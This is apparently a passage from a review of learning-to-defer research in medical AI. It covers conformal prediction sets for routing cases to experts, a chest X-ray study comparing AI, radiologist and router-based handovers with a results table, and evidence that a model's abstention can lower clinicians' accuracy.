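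*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a calibrated form of uncertainty, for this. The method replaces a single label with a set of plausible labels. It tunes the size of the set on cases with known answers, so that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set for a skin lesion is "melanoma or harmless mole", the system sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those two apart. In tests on everyday photographs and skin lesions, the method kept its accuracy with up to 91.3% fewer training labels per expert. There is still no direct evidence that giving an agent such calibrated sets makes its answers more accurate.

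Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays to test a handover. A small model, the router, assigned the decision on each finding to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who had seen the AI's output.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
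| Radiologist with the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between the AI and a radiologist alone | 92.0% |
| Router choosing among all three | 97.5% |

The ordinary handover, in the fourth row, gained nothing. The version with all three options did far better and sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. But it did just as well when the router received only the name of the finding, without the image or the AI's output. The router had evidently learned which reader to use for each finding, and could not have been recognising doubtful X-rays. The gain is surprisingly large for a fixed rule, especially as the finding's name did not help in choosing between two readers. The researchers also combined several radiologists' readings into one, so the result may not hold for an individual radiologist.

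They repeated the test on two larger datasets and again found that the three-way choice worked best. But in those tests they simulated both the AI's predictions and the readings of radiologists who had seen its output.

A handover can also change how well the person performs. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. A developer therefore has to measure clinicians' accuracy on the cases the system hands over, with the message the system shows them, because their usual accuracy may overstate how well they do on those cases.
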